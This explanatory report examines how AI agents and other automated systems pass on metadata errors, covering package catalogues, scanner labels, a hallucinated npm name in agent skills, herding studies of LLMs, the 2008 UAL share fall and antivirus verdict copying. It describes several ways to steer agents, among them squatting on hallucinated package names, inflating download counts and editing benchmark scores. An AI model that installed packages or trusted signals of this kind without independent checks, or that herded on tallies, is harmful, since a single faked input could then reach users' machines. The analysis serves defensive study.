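# How errors and manipulation spread when AI agents rely on metadata made by other automated systems

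## What machine-made metadata is and how errors in it spread

AI agents are AI systems that search, choose and act for a user over several steps. They base many of their choices on metadata, which is information they read about a thing instead of reading the thing itself, such as a date, search rank, score, safety label or summary. Search engines, scanners, scoring formulas and other AI models produce much of this metadata, often without a person looking at it. If the metadata is wrong or fake, an agent may act on it and pass it to the next system, which may have no way to tell how many people or systems looked at the original.

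The pattern is easiest to see in software. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes coding agents as systems that break a goal into steps, call tools such as compilers and search engines, run code and revise their own output with little human help. Suppose a developer asks one of them for a library that reads calendar files. The agent runs a search and gets a page of links and titles. It looks up two of the names in a catalogue and finds a short description and a score for each. One has two million downloads a week and a clean result from a malware scanner, so the agent adds it to the project and installs it without ever opening the code.

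The package in this example comes from a registry, the official store where authors publish packages and other machines install them (npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python). A catalogue is a third-party site that lists packages or agent tools hosted elsewhere. The download count is metadata, and it becomes a signal when the agent treats it as evidence that the package is good or safe. If the catalogue calculated its score from the download count, and the search engine ranked the package highly because the catalogue did, then the count, the score and the ranking are all the same evidence, though they look like three separate reasons to install. The agent is then at the end of a trust cascade, a series of systems in which each accepts the previous one's output as evidence and passes it on without checking the original.

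Real products work much like this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a search tool that returns only links and page titles, according to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025). Context7, a catalogue of library documentation for coding agents, answers a lookup with entries that give a description, a count of code snippets, a trust score and a benchmark score. According to Context7's documentation page *resolveLibraryId*, the agent receives the tool with instructions to favour close name matches, relevant descriptions, more snippets, better reputation and higher benchmark scores. The engineer Shannon explains in *Quality and Safety in Context7* that the trust score for a code repository draws on factors such as the age of the owner's account, its followers and the stars users have given its projects, while the score for a website draws on factors such as backlinks and domain authority.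 The benchmark score measures how well the documentation answers generated questions. Context7 screens submissions for hidden instructions aimed at agents, but neither score depends on anyone having read the library's code.

Scanner labels can also rest on very little evidence. On 16 February 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *react-modernization* (2026) gave a skill (a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a task) the verdict "Fail", although the analysis below it called the only flagged address a negligible risk. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), from the same day, carries a milder warning because the skill downloads and runs a script, which is an unrelated and more substantial concern. An agent that reads only the labels would take the first page's finding to be the more serious one.

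It is less clear how often agents make this kind of choice. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) added a new dependency, an outside package that the project relies on. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) counted 53,277 individual edits that agents made to dependency files, 45% of which were additions. The two results are hard to compare because one pull request can add many packages and the studies may define an addition differently.

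### Why agents read metadata at all

Reading everything is slow and expensive. A software package can contain thousands of files, and it may depend on other packages that have dependencies of their own. A model can also work with only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context, and tool designers try to keep that space free. In the agent framework Strands Agents, the web tool by default hands a fetched page to a second agent, and the main agent gets only that agent's answer. Claude Code works similarly. Zyte, a web-data company, quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that for most fetches Claude receives a small model's answer about the page, which makes the tool "lossy by design". Not every tool does this. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which developers call from their own programs, passes the full text to the model.

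Often, the person who might once have checked no longer does either. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans starts in a mode where a classifier, rather than the user, decides most permission requests. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes an automated and largely unreviewed channel through which outside libraries now enter projects.

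Agents should not ignore metadata. Singla and colleagues found that when agents added or updated a package, 2.46% of the versions they chose had an already public vulnerability, compared with 1.64% for human developers. This gap is weak evidence that agents choose worse, because the agents and the humans may have had different tasks. But in 87% of the agents' bad choices, a patched version was already available. Security advisories are metadata, and these agents would have done better to read them. Human developers don't read all the code they install either, and this works because someone in the chain has examined the code itself.

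A system's own documentation sometimes says that its entries have gone largely unchecked. The MCP Registry is a catalogue of MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that package registries such as npm hold the code, while the MCP Registry holds only metadata that points to it. The MCP Registry verifies that a publisher controls the account or domain in the server's name, but it leaves security scanning to the package registries upstream and the marketplaces downstream. The project's moderation policy tells consumers to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". That warning does not appear in the entry itself, so an agent that finds the listing in a marketplace will see a name and a description in an official format.

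### Three ways a chain fails

In the simplest failure, systems copy an honest error. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a nonexistent package, react-codeshift, whose name a language model made up. The name got into skill files, which people copied, forked and translated without checking it, and by January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to install the package. Eriksen, who works at the security company Aikido, registered the name on npm first, left the package empty, and began to see downloads. An attacker who had registered it instead could have put code on the machine of every agent that followed the instruction. Someone who searched for the name to see whether it was real would have found 237 apparent confirmations, all with the same origin.

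A chain also fails when somebody fakes a signal at its source, for instance with a script that inflates a download count. The faker only needs to change the inputs to a score, because downstream systems will then spread the result automatically. Context7's rules could allow this kind of manipulation. An owner who claims a library there can edit the benchmark questions, and the benchmark score affects which libraries come first in retrieval. The rule makes sense because owners know what developers really ask, and Shannon reports no abuse of it, but it does let owners influence their own libraries' scores.

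The remaining failure is a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes its own input, and it can happen without any error or manipulation. Context7 gives "verified" status to libraries that are among the 100 most used by agents and have a trust score of at least 6, and Shannon writes that the company plans to use this status in its ranking. Agents would then retrieve a library partly because agents had retrieved it before. A good library deserves that advantage, but a mediocre one that became popular early would get it too.

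Copied errors, fakes and loops need different repairs. A copied error can be corrected at its source, although the copies may remain wrong. Fixing a fake requires making the signal harder to forge. A loop has no original to correct, so the only fix is to keep the system's past choices out of the evidence or label them as such. Real cases mix the three. For example, a faked installation count can attract a package's first users, whose installations then raise the true count.

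### The arithmetic of false agreement

If a package is as likely to be good as bad, the odds that it is good are 1 to 1. A positive signal, such as a clean scanner verdict, might be four times as likely for a good package as for a bad one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then multiplies the odds by four for each such signal. Three signals raise the odds to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or a 98.5% probability that the package is good.

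The multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning that an error in one would not follow from an error in another. If two of the three verdicts are copies of the third, they match it whatever the package is like. They add no evidence, so the correct odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

| What the agent sees | Correct odds | Correct chance that the package is good | Belief of an agent that treats every signal as independent |
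|---|---|---|---|
| One positive signal | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Three independent positive signals | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| One positive signal and two copies of it | 4 to 1 | 80% | 98.5% |
| The same, plus one independent negative signal | 1 to 1 | 50% | 94% |

An agent that counts copies as separate evidence expects one bad package in 65 but gets one in five, thirteen times as many. The last row is more worrying. It assumes the agent also finds a new negative signal, perhaps by running the package's tests, that is four times as likely for a bad package as for a good one. This signal cancels one positive and should return the agent's estimate to even odds, but the agent still judges the package more likely good than bad because it counts the copies separately.

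Faking lowers the ratio for each signal. A ratio of four could come from a clean verdict that appears on 80% of good packages and 20% of bad ones. If fakers get the verdict onto half of the bad packages, the ratio drops to 80/50, or 1.6, and three independent signals of that quality give odds of about 4.1 to 1, roughly the same as three copies of one sound signal. The odds would be lower still if a faker bought all three signals for the same package, because the signals would no longer be independent. If fakers get the verdict onto 80% of the bad packages, the ratio is one and the signal carries no information, however many systems repeat it.

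### Informational cascades

The errors so far have come from a reader who counts badly, but two economics papers from 1992 showed that a crowd can be wrong even when every member counts perfectly.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) starts with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. The first person to arrive has the only tip for A and goes there. The second person infers this tip from the first person's choice. It cancels their own tip for B, so they rely on the 51% odds and also choose A. They would have chosen A with either tip, so their choice gives the people behind them no new information, and everyone after them reasons the same way. All hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make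 it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named the informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. It begins when a person who has seen what others did is best off doing the same, whatever their own information suggests. It differs from a trust cascade, where the systems skip the check, because everyone in an informational cascade has checked and then has good reason to disregard the result.

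Their simplest model applies to software with little change. A package is good or bad with equal probability, and agents decide in turn whether to adopt it. Each agent runs a private test that gives the right answer with probability p, here 70%, and can see earlier agents' choices but not their test results. An agent with no reason to prefer either option tosses a coin. The names below come from *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021).

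1. Ann has only her own test and follows it. Say she adopts.
2. Bob infers that Ann's test was positive. If his is positive too, he adopts. If it is negative, the two cancel and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees two adoptions. Ann's test was certainly positive and Bob's probably was. Even if Carol's own test is negative, the odds are still about 1.3 to 1 that the package is good, so she adopts.
4. Dan sees three adoptions, but he knows that Carol would have adopted either way. He has learned nothing from her, he is in the position she was in, and so is everyone after him.

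Had Ann and Bob made opposite choices, these would have cancelled and Carol would have started afresh, exactly like Ann.

The chance of a wrong outcome follows from these steps. Let the package be bad. Ann and Bob both adopt it with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, which is 19.5% at p = 0.7. They both reject it with probability p(1+p)/2, or 59.5%. In the other 21% of cases they split and the process begins again with the next two agents. Only the cases that end in agreement matter in the long run, so the chance of a wrong cascade is 0.195/0.79, about 25%. In general form:

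(1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²))

The same figure holds for a good package that everyone ends up rejecting. Cascades also start quickly. After ten agents, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 0.04%.

An agent that ignored the others would be right 70% of the time. Watching an unlimited number of predecessors raises that to 75%, but a majority vote of 25 independent tests of the same quality would be right about 98% of the time. An observer who understood the model and saw a thousand adoptions in a row should be no more than about 75% sure that the package is good, because only Ann's and Bob's choices contained any information.

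If Ann's test is slightly better than everyone else's, Bob should always defer to her, and so should all who follow. The whole crowd then relies on a single test, and the crowd's accuracy falls from 75% to barely above 70%. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a person a fashion leader in their 2021 survey. A scanner with a slightly better reputation than its rivals could play the same role. Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in a cascade knows how little evidence it rests on, so a modest piece of public news can overturn it.

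### Where the model fits machines

The cascade model fits well where agents see a tally of decisions, such as a download count, without the reasons behind them. Installing is also an all-or-nothing act, and a cascade needs coarse actions. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey that if each agent's action varied finely with its private information, later agents could work out that information and learning would continue. They also report a field study by Duan, Gu and Whinston, who found that downloads of free software on CNET fell steeply with each step down the popularity ranking, and who favoured cascades over several rival explanations.

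The model assumes that agents cannot see each other's evidence. That is usually true of people, but automated systems can share theirs. A scanner can publish its full log with its verdict, and a build system can attach provenance, a record of where a file came from and what was done to it. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared hidden and visible evidence in 1992. When test results are visible, later agents can use every result, even one that the agent who ran the test did not follow, and a long enough run of contrary results will reverse the group's choice. Machine cascades of this kind are therefore avoidable in principle. They persist where a catalogue publishes a score without the evidence for it, either because it withholds the evidence or because it never had it.

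In other respects machines may do worse than the model. Many agents run no test at all. Banerjee allows for people with no signal of their own, who simply imitate others. Language models also may not discount a crowd as Dan does. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, with each playing hundreds of agents in succession. An agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs it also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. When agents saw the counts, their recommendations moved away from their independent judgement, by a standard measure, about nine times as far as in a well-known experiment with human listeners, and four times as far when the list was also sorted by popularity. Later choices moved back towards independent taste in 15 of 16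 runs of the human experiment, but the models showed no consistent correction.

The comparison with humans is loose, since the people heard music and the models read lyrics. More capable models also herded less, so models newer than those tested may do better. *Herd Behavior* (2025), a study by Cho and colleagues, found that agents switch answers most often when they are unsure and their peers seem confident. But when *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran that experiment as a round-table discussion instead of showing agents a written tally, the herding shrank or disappeared. One of its objections is that models recognise a textbook conformity test, and this could apply to the song experiment too. For metadata, though, the original set-up is arguably the realistic one, because catalogues also show written tallies.

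The largest departure from the model is in the private tests. The model assumes that Ann's and Bob's errors are independent, but if both are copies of the same language model reading the same description, their errors are correlated before either sees what the other did. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with agents that answered forecasting questions and found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same language model. By the usual formula for the effective number of independent sources, n/(1+(n−1)ρ), where n is the number of agents and ρ the correlation, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten got 67.6% of the questions right, and a single agent got 70.2%. Theoretical work had anticipated the general problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg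 and Raghavan (2021) with showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

Models from different vendors often make similar errors, so mixing them helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. This undermines the common safeguard of having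 one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model as a judge, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how often independent models would agree. The one-third baseline assumes that each wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong answer is especially plausible, even models with nothing in common would tend to choose it. The reason for the agreement hardly matters to an agent evaluating a package. If a misleading description that fools one model would also fool the next, the second model's verdict adds little to the first.

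## A wrong date and the 2008 fall in United Airlines shares

On 8 September 2008, shares in UAL, the parent company of United Airlines, lost about three quarters of their value within minutes because traders mistook an article about United's December 2002 bankruptcy filing for news. United had emerged from bankruptcy in 2006. The article was accurate except for its date, which a search engine, a financial newsletter and a news agency each accepted in turn. The case predates AI agents, but it is unusually well documented because the two companies whose computers started the chain of events both published timestamps.

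### From a newspaper archive to Google News

The Chicago Tribune ran the article on 10 December 2002, and it stayed for years in the online archive of the South Florida Sun Sentinel, which Tribune Company also owned. The Sun Sentinel's business page had an automatic list headed "Popular Stories Business: Most Viewed". According to Tribune Company's press release *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008), the article received a single visit at 1:00:34 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 7 September. Hardly anyone was reading the business pages at that hour, and the company believes this one visit put the article on the list.

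The chain therefore began with a popularity ranking that was probably based on one reader. A minimum number of visits, or a limit on the age of listed stories, would have kept the article off the list. Instead, the list gave it a new link on a current page, under a label that implied many readers.

*Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's account of what happened next. Google's crawler, a program that fetches web pages for the company's index, copied the business page at 1:17:35 a.m., when the link to the article was not there, and again at 1:36:38, when it was. It fetched the article 19 seconds later. The article had no dateline, but the page had the current date, "September 7, 2008", at the top. The crawler found no other date, so it indexed the story as new. The first reader arrived from Google News three minutes later.

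Google also added its own date. Cohen writes that the index recorded the day of the crawl, and Tribune says the Google News listing was dated 6 September. It was still 6 September in California when the crawler fetched the page, so the date probably came from Google's clock, not the newspaper. People who saw the listing would naturally have taken that date for the publication date.

The page held clues to the story's real age. Harvey (2008), in *Probe into how Google mix-up caused $1 billion run on United*, reported that Tribune's spokesman pointed to readers' comments from 2002 and a UAL share price of 97 cents, when the shares were by then trading at around $12. A crawler of the time might not have been able to use either clue, but Google's own records would have been easier to check. Tribune says the crawler had visited the same article at the same address on 2 and 3 September, which would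 show that the story wasn't new. Cohen does not mention those visits.

Google News never showed the article on its headline pages, but people could find it by searching. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google also emailed it to users who had set up alerts about UAL. Tribune says most of Sunday's growing traffic to the article came from Google. Those visits may well have helped keep it on the "most viewed" list, which would have created a small feedback loop.

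### The human hop

The next step was a person's decision. On Monday morning a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, an investment newsletter in Florida, searched Google for "bankruptcy 2008", a routine search at the firm. The United story was the top result, according to *Site posts old story on bankrupt United* (Freed, 2008). In the Los Angeles Times' *Old Web news causes crash in UAL shares* (2008), the newsletter's publisher, Richard Lehmann, attributed the mistake to the story's date of 6 September and its appearance on a current page that also mentioned Hurricane Ike. The story's text gave "Monday morning" as the time of United's filing, which by coincidence matched the day of the search.

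The reporter could have called United, read the article closely enough to notice the share price, or looked for a second report, since every news wire would have covered a new bankruptcy at a major airline. Lehmann defended the summary as an accurate version of the Tribune story and saw no need to change the firm's procedure. The summary was accurate, but it left out most of the evidence that could have exposed the error. The headline that reached Bloomberg's terminals, which traders use for news and prices, was "United Airlines files for Ch. 11 to cut costs".

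Lehmann told Freed that all Bloomberg users could see the headline, and a Bloomberg spokeswoman said that the company did not edit material from third parties. One of Bloomberg's own journalists then made the same mistake. Harvey reports that the journalist, who was working on the story of the falling shares, found the article on the Sun Sentinel's site and posted a headline about the bankruptcy a minute after Bloomberg had carried United's denial. The journalist had gone back to the original, but it was the same undated page that had misled the newsletter, so it was not an independent source.

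### Ten minutes of trading

Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, pieced together the morning from press reports and trading data.

| Eastern time, 8 September | Event | UAL share price |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening | Previous Friday's close | $12.30 |
| About 10:53 | Newsletter posts its summary on Bloomberg | $11.85 |
| About 10:57 | Steep fall begins | |
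| 11:00 | Lowest price | $3.00 |
| About 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| End of day | Close, down 11.2% from Friday | $10.92 |

Contemporary reports disagree about some of these times. Freed says the newsletter posted the item at 10:43 but also that the price reached $4.62 about five minutes later, which fits 10:53 much better. Carvalho and colleagues put Bloomberg's own bankruptcy headline at about 11:03, and Harvey puts it at 11:07. The price had already reached its low by either time, so the newsletter's item must have set off the fall.

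At its lowest price, UAL had lost about $1.2 billion in market value, and five airlines together had lost about $3.5 billion. Most of these paper losses soon reversed. Investors who sold near the bottom lost money for good, because Nasdaq let every trade from 10:55 to 11:08 stand, as the Los Angeles Times' *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008) noted.

It is uncertain how much of the selling was automatic. The Wall Street Journal reported that programs trading on headlines and earnings data made roughly a quarter of New York Stock Exchange trades in late August 2008, and it blamed them for worsening the damage. Mark Palmer, whose company designed automated trading software, described a "cascade effect" to the New York Times, in which one program sells on the news and others react to its order. Language Log's *Economic linguistics* (2008) quoted this account and pointed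 out that the Times had offered no proof that such a cascade happened with United. The speed of the fall makes a cascade plausible, but frightened people reading the same headline could also have sold within four minutes.

### The price after the correction

By the time trading resumed at 12:30, Bloomberg had carried both United's denial and a correction. If the false report and its correction cancelled out, the share price should have returned to where it would have been anyway. To estimate that level, Carvalho and colleagues modelled how UAL's shares normally moved with the stock market, other airlines and the price of oil:

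r(UAL) − r₀ = c + β₁[r(market) − r₀] + β₂[r(airlines) − r₀] + β₃[r(oil) − r₀] + e

Each r is a return over a short period, r₀ is the return on a risk-free asset, c is a constant, and e is the part of the return that the three factors don't explain. They estimated the βs from prices at 15-minute intervals between 3 March and 5 September 2008. They then used the actual movements of the market, airlines and oil from 8 September onwards to predict returns, and added these up to get the price path they expected without the false report.

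The actual share price stayed below the model's two-standard-error band, roughly a 95% range, for three trading sessions. Over the rest of that week it averaged 19% below the predicted price. It returned to the predicted level only on the seventh day after the episode, and from 16 to 24 September the average gap was 0.3%.

Carvalho and colleagues tested several explanations for the delay but could not account for it. The halt might have scared off traders and made the shares harder to sell, but the gap between buying and selling prices was normal on the following days and trading volume was, if anything, high. Investors might have become warier of all news about United, but the volatility expected in that case did not appear. Worries about banks might also have affected the shares, since United had financial ties to JP Morgan Chase and this was the week before Lehman Brothers collapsed, but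 adding bank shares to the model hardly changed the result.

The delay is large enough to take seriously, but this is a single case, and the model explains only about 40% of the variation in UAL's returns. Any other news about United that week would be counted as an effect of the false report. Four other big American airlines were down 26% to 32% at their lowest that morning, and they also took about a week to return to their predicted prices. Carvalho and colleagues see this as contagion from the false report. Something else could also have been depressing American airlines, which the model might not capture because its airline index is worldwide. Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper (2014) studied the same episode in *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?* and found that other airlines and United's suppliers rebounded after the retraction. Carvalho and colleagues attribute the difference to that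 study's broad industry indices. Both teams agree that United itself took days to recover.

### Tribune and Google blame each other

United blamed the Sun Sentinel for posting the old article "with the date changed". Tribune at first blamed Google, suggesting that the search engine had drawn readers to the article over the weekend and that their visits had pushed it onto the "most viewed" list. Google replied that its crawler had fetched the article only because the list linked to it.

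The timestamps settled this in Google's favour. Tribune Company's *Tribune Findings on United Airlines Story From December 2002* (2008), issued the next day, confirmed that the link appeared before the crawl, and gave a time for the first visit from Google News within two seconds of Google's. Tribune then argued instead that it had not republished anything, that the article's address had never changed, and that Google should have recognised a page it had crawled only days before. It also said it had asked Google months earlier to stop using the crawler on its newspapers' sites for Google News. Google replied that the page gave no date except the current one.

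Accounts of what the newspaper did still differ. Columbia Journalism Review's *Everything Old Is New Again* (2008) says the Sun Sentinel admitted to republishing the story by mistake without its date, which contradicts both Tribune releases. An automatic link to an archived page seems more likely, since Tribune's account is detailed and matches Google's record of a new link appearing.

On the evidence, the Sun Sentinel and Google were both at fault, and either could have stopped the error. The Sun Sentinel had the easier fix. Search experts told The Wall Street Journal that a publication date on the article would have prevented the mix-up. It would also have protected every later reader, as well as Google. But Google gave the undated article a specific date. Marking it "date unknown" would have given the newsletter's reporter a reason to look further. The newsletter was also at fault, because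 its reporter was the first person in the chain who had both the article and the time to read it.

Some UAL investors suspected that someone had manipulated the traffic. Tribune said it saw no sign of fraud, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, opened a preliminary inquiry into possible improper behaviour, according to the Benton Institute's *SEC Opens Early Inquiry Into UAL Glitch*. If Tribune is right that one visit was enough, a manipulator would have needed very little effort.

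### A deliberate fake in 2013

Five years later, on 23 April 2013, hackers deliberately planted a false report. They took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The tweet went out at 1:07 p.m. and was retweeted about 4,000 times before Twitter suspended the account, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12 p.m. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 150 points but quickly recovered. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the drop briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

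Trading programs had a clear way to react to such a message. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) describes services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that tagged the words in news articles, scored each for sentiment and supplied the results to trading algorithms. A sentence that combined the White House, an explosion and an injured president would presumably score very badly. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading told Zarroli (2013), in *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop*, that high-speed programs almost certainly made the fall so fast. Saluzzi is an experienced trader, but he inferred this from the timing, and trading records would be better evidence.

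A trading program receives the same headline whether it began as a mistake or a lie, so intent made little difference to how the two reports spread. Intent could, however, affect how the price recovers. Carvalho and colleagues argue that a hoaxer who trades on the false news helps reverse the price movement when taking the profit, so a hoax should have a smaller lasting effect on the price than an accident. The two stock hoaxes they cite don't clearly support this. Shares in Emulex fell by more than 58% in August 2000 after a fake press release and still closed 6.5% down, although the fraud reportedly came to light that day. PairGain rose by more than 30% in April 1999 on a fake takeover story and closed 10.3% up.

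Whether an error is accidental or deliberate affects which checks will catch it. The 2008 article was genuine and nobody had tried to hide its age, so it still contained a 97-cent share price, and anyone who read it carefully could have caught the mistake. Hackers posted the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's real account, so a trader who checked the original would have found the same claim. Only an independent source could expose it, such as the White House or the agency's corporate communications feed, which the hackers did not control. *Hackers cause stir with 'Obama injured' AP tweet* (2013) says the agency used that feed to respond almost immediately.

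## Antivirus verdicts copied from one scanner to the next

VirusTotal, a free service that Google runs, scans an uploaded file with more than 70 engines (the parts of antivirus products that judge files) from dozens of security companies and lists their verdicts. People and programs often decide whether a file is safe using only the count at the top, such as "34/72", which means that 34 of 72 engines flagged it. These verdicts are not all independent, because some engines share technology and some vendors have copied others' verdicts. Scanners now judge agent skills too, and *After the Party* (2026) studies this for the agent OpenClaw.

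### How a verdict travels

VirusTotal calculates a submitted file's hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents, and checks whether it already has a report. If not, it sends the file to antivirus engines, as *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) describes. Each engine returns a label, which may be the name of a malware family. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, it shares the results with the person who submitted the file and with participating vendors, who use them to improve their products. VirusTotal also forwards files to vendors whose engines missed them, according to *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* (Harley and Canto, 2011). A vendor therefore learns that its rivals have flagged a file and gets a copy to examine.

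Examining a suspicious file properly takes time, and by 2011 VirusTotal was sending antivirus companies tens of thousands of them a day. Copying other companies' verdicts is much faster and usually gives the right answer, because a file that several competent companies flag is probably malware. Even a careful analyst would want to know what rivals had found. The problem arises when a vendor adds a detection without analyzing the file.

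Product tests gave vendors another reason to copy verdicts. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, described the problem in *On the way to better testing*, published on its research site Securelist. Magazines wanted tests with hundreds of thousands of files, far more than testers could check. Testers classified the files they couldn't check partly by what existing scanners reported. If several scanners wrongly flagged a harmless file, a vendor that correctly left it alone would appear to have missed malware, and could improve its score by flagging the file too.

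### Kaspersky's experiment

A German computer magazine was the first to test whether scanners copy each other's verdicts. It created one clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 clean files. It added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 several times over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010.

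The usual figures are therefore correct, but "up to 14" is a maximum. ESET, a rival whose product had not flagged the files, noted in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several of the vendors had flagged only one or two. At least one had called them only "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. Some engines may also have reacted to the files themselves, because at least two flagged a trivial program later built with the same compiler and settings. Kaspersky acknowledged that aggressive heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting suspicious files) probably explained some detections. Results for the ten files without a fake detection could have shown how many detections had this cause, but Kaspersky's post doesn't give them.

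Kaspersky also had a stake in the result. It was complaining about copycats at the time, and it chose the files, ran the test and announced the result to the press. It did say that its own product had sometimes made the same mistake. Still, its main critic accepted the basic finding. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kaspersky's Magnus Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley jointly wrote that false detections can pass from one vendor to the next, and that this biases product tests.

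A case from the same spring is easier to trace. Panda Security had published a harmless program that its servers flagged on purpose, so that customers could check their connection to them. On 20 March 2010 Kaspersky's engine began to flag the program as "Backdoor.Win32.Bredolab.djl", although it had nothing to do with the Bredolab malware family. By mid-May about 20 more products were flagging it, 14 of them under a Bredolab name. Two used the same suffix, "djl". Two analysts working separately would be unlikely to settle on the same wrong family and variant, even if both mistook a harmless program for malware. Kaspersky had removed its detection by 3 June, but a scan on 18 June still showed 18 products flagging the program.

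Dr.Web, another Russian vendor, ran a test without planting any detection. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent testing laboratories two slightly modified clean files and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all products did a week later. Sharov was recalling an experiment from more than three years earlier, and Dr.Web had a commercial interest in showing that its competitors copied verdicts.

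### The sabotage allegations

In August 2015, Reuters reported allegations by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees, in an investigation that iTnews ran in full as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. They said the company had tricked rivals into flagging harmless files over a period of more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They also said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies that copied Kaspersky's work.

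In one technique they described, engineers took a common program file, inserted bad code and sent the result anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals would flag the doctored file, and if it looked enough like the original, their products would flag the original too. A proper examination would have cleared the harmless files in the 2010 experiment, but these doctored files contained bad code, so a vendor could examine one properly, flag it correctly and still end up disabling a clean program on its customers' computers.

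Kaspersky denied running any such campaign and said it had been a victim itself in November 2012, when someone manipulated it into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. In a statement quoted in *Kaspersky accused of creating fake malware to trip up competitors*, the company called the 2010 test a "one-time experiment" with useless, harmless files.

There is good evidence that somebody carried out such attacks. Microsoft's Dennis Batchelder described a case from March 2013 in which the company's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code because it resembled a doctored copy. His team then found thousands of altered files. AVG reported waves of bad samples over about four years, and Avast found doctored network drivers. The evidence that Kaspersky was responsible is much weaker. The two former employees would not describe any specific attack in detail,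 and Reuters had nothing linking Kaspersky to the printer case. The Register (2015) reported that Liam O'Murchu of Symantec, a competitor, said his company had investigated the attacks and had suspects, but that Kaspersky was not one of them.

A May 2016 Reuters report, which Arab News published as *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data*, described the allegation as a case of a copying victim "resorting to sabotage in retaliation" and left out the denial.

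### What timing can show

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) looked for dependence between engines on a much larger scale in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. They chose 14,423 Windows files that VirusTotal had first received on 31 August 2018, had it rescan them every day for more than a year, and recorded which of 65 engines flagged each file each day. The engines changed their labels about 2.6 million times, and more than half of these changes were part of glitches that soon reversed.

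Sixteen engines fell into five groups with almost identical verdict histories. In the largest group, which included BitDefender, GData and Emsisoft, any two engines matched almost perfectly on about 98% of the files. That figure overstates how closely they agreed on difficult cases, since nearly half the files never had more than one detection on any day. But the other 49 engines, which scanned the same files, did not form such tight groups.

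Shared engines or ownership can explain some of the groups. ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine, and the companies behind AVG and Avast had merged. *MalDICT* (2023) later identified 11 products in its own dataset that used BitDefender's engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. Other groups are harder to explain. Microsoft and Cyren matched two McAfee products closely, although neither belonged to McAfee.

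To find out who might be following whom, Zhu and colleagues looked at the order of the changes:

influence of A on B = (A's label changes that B repeats within seven days) / (all of A's label changes)

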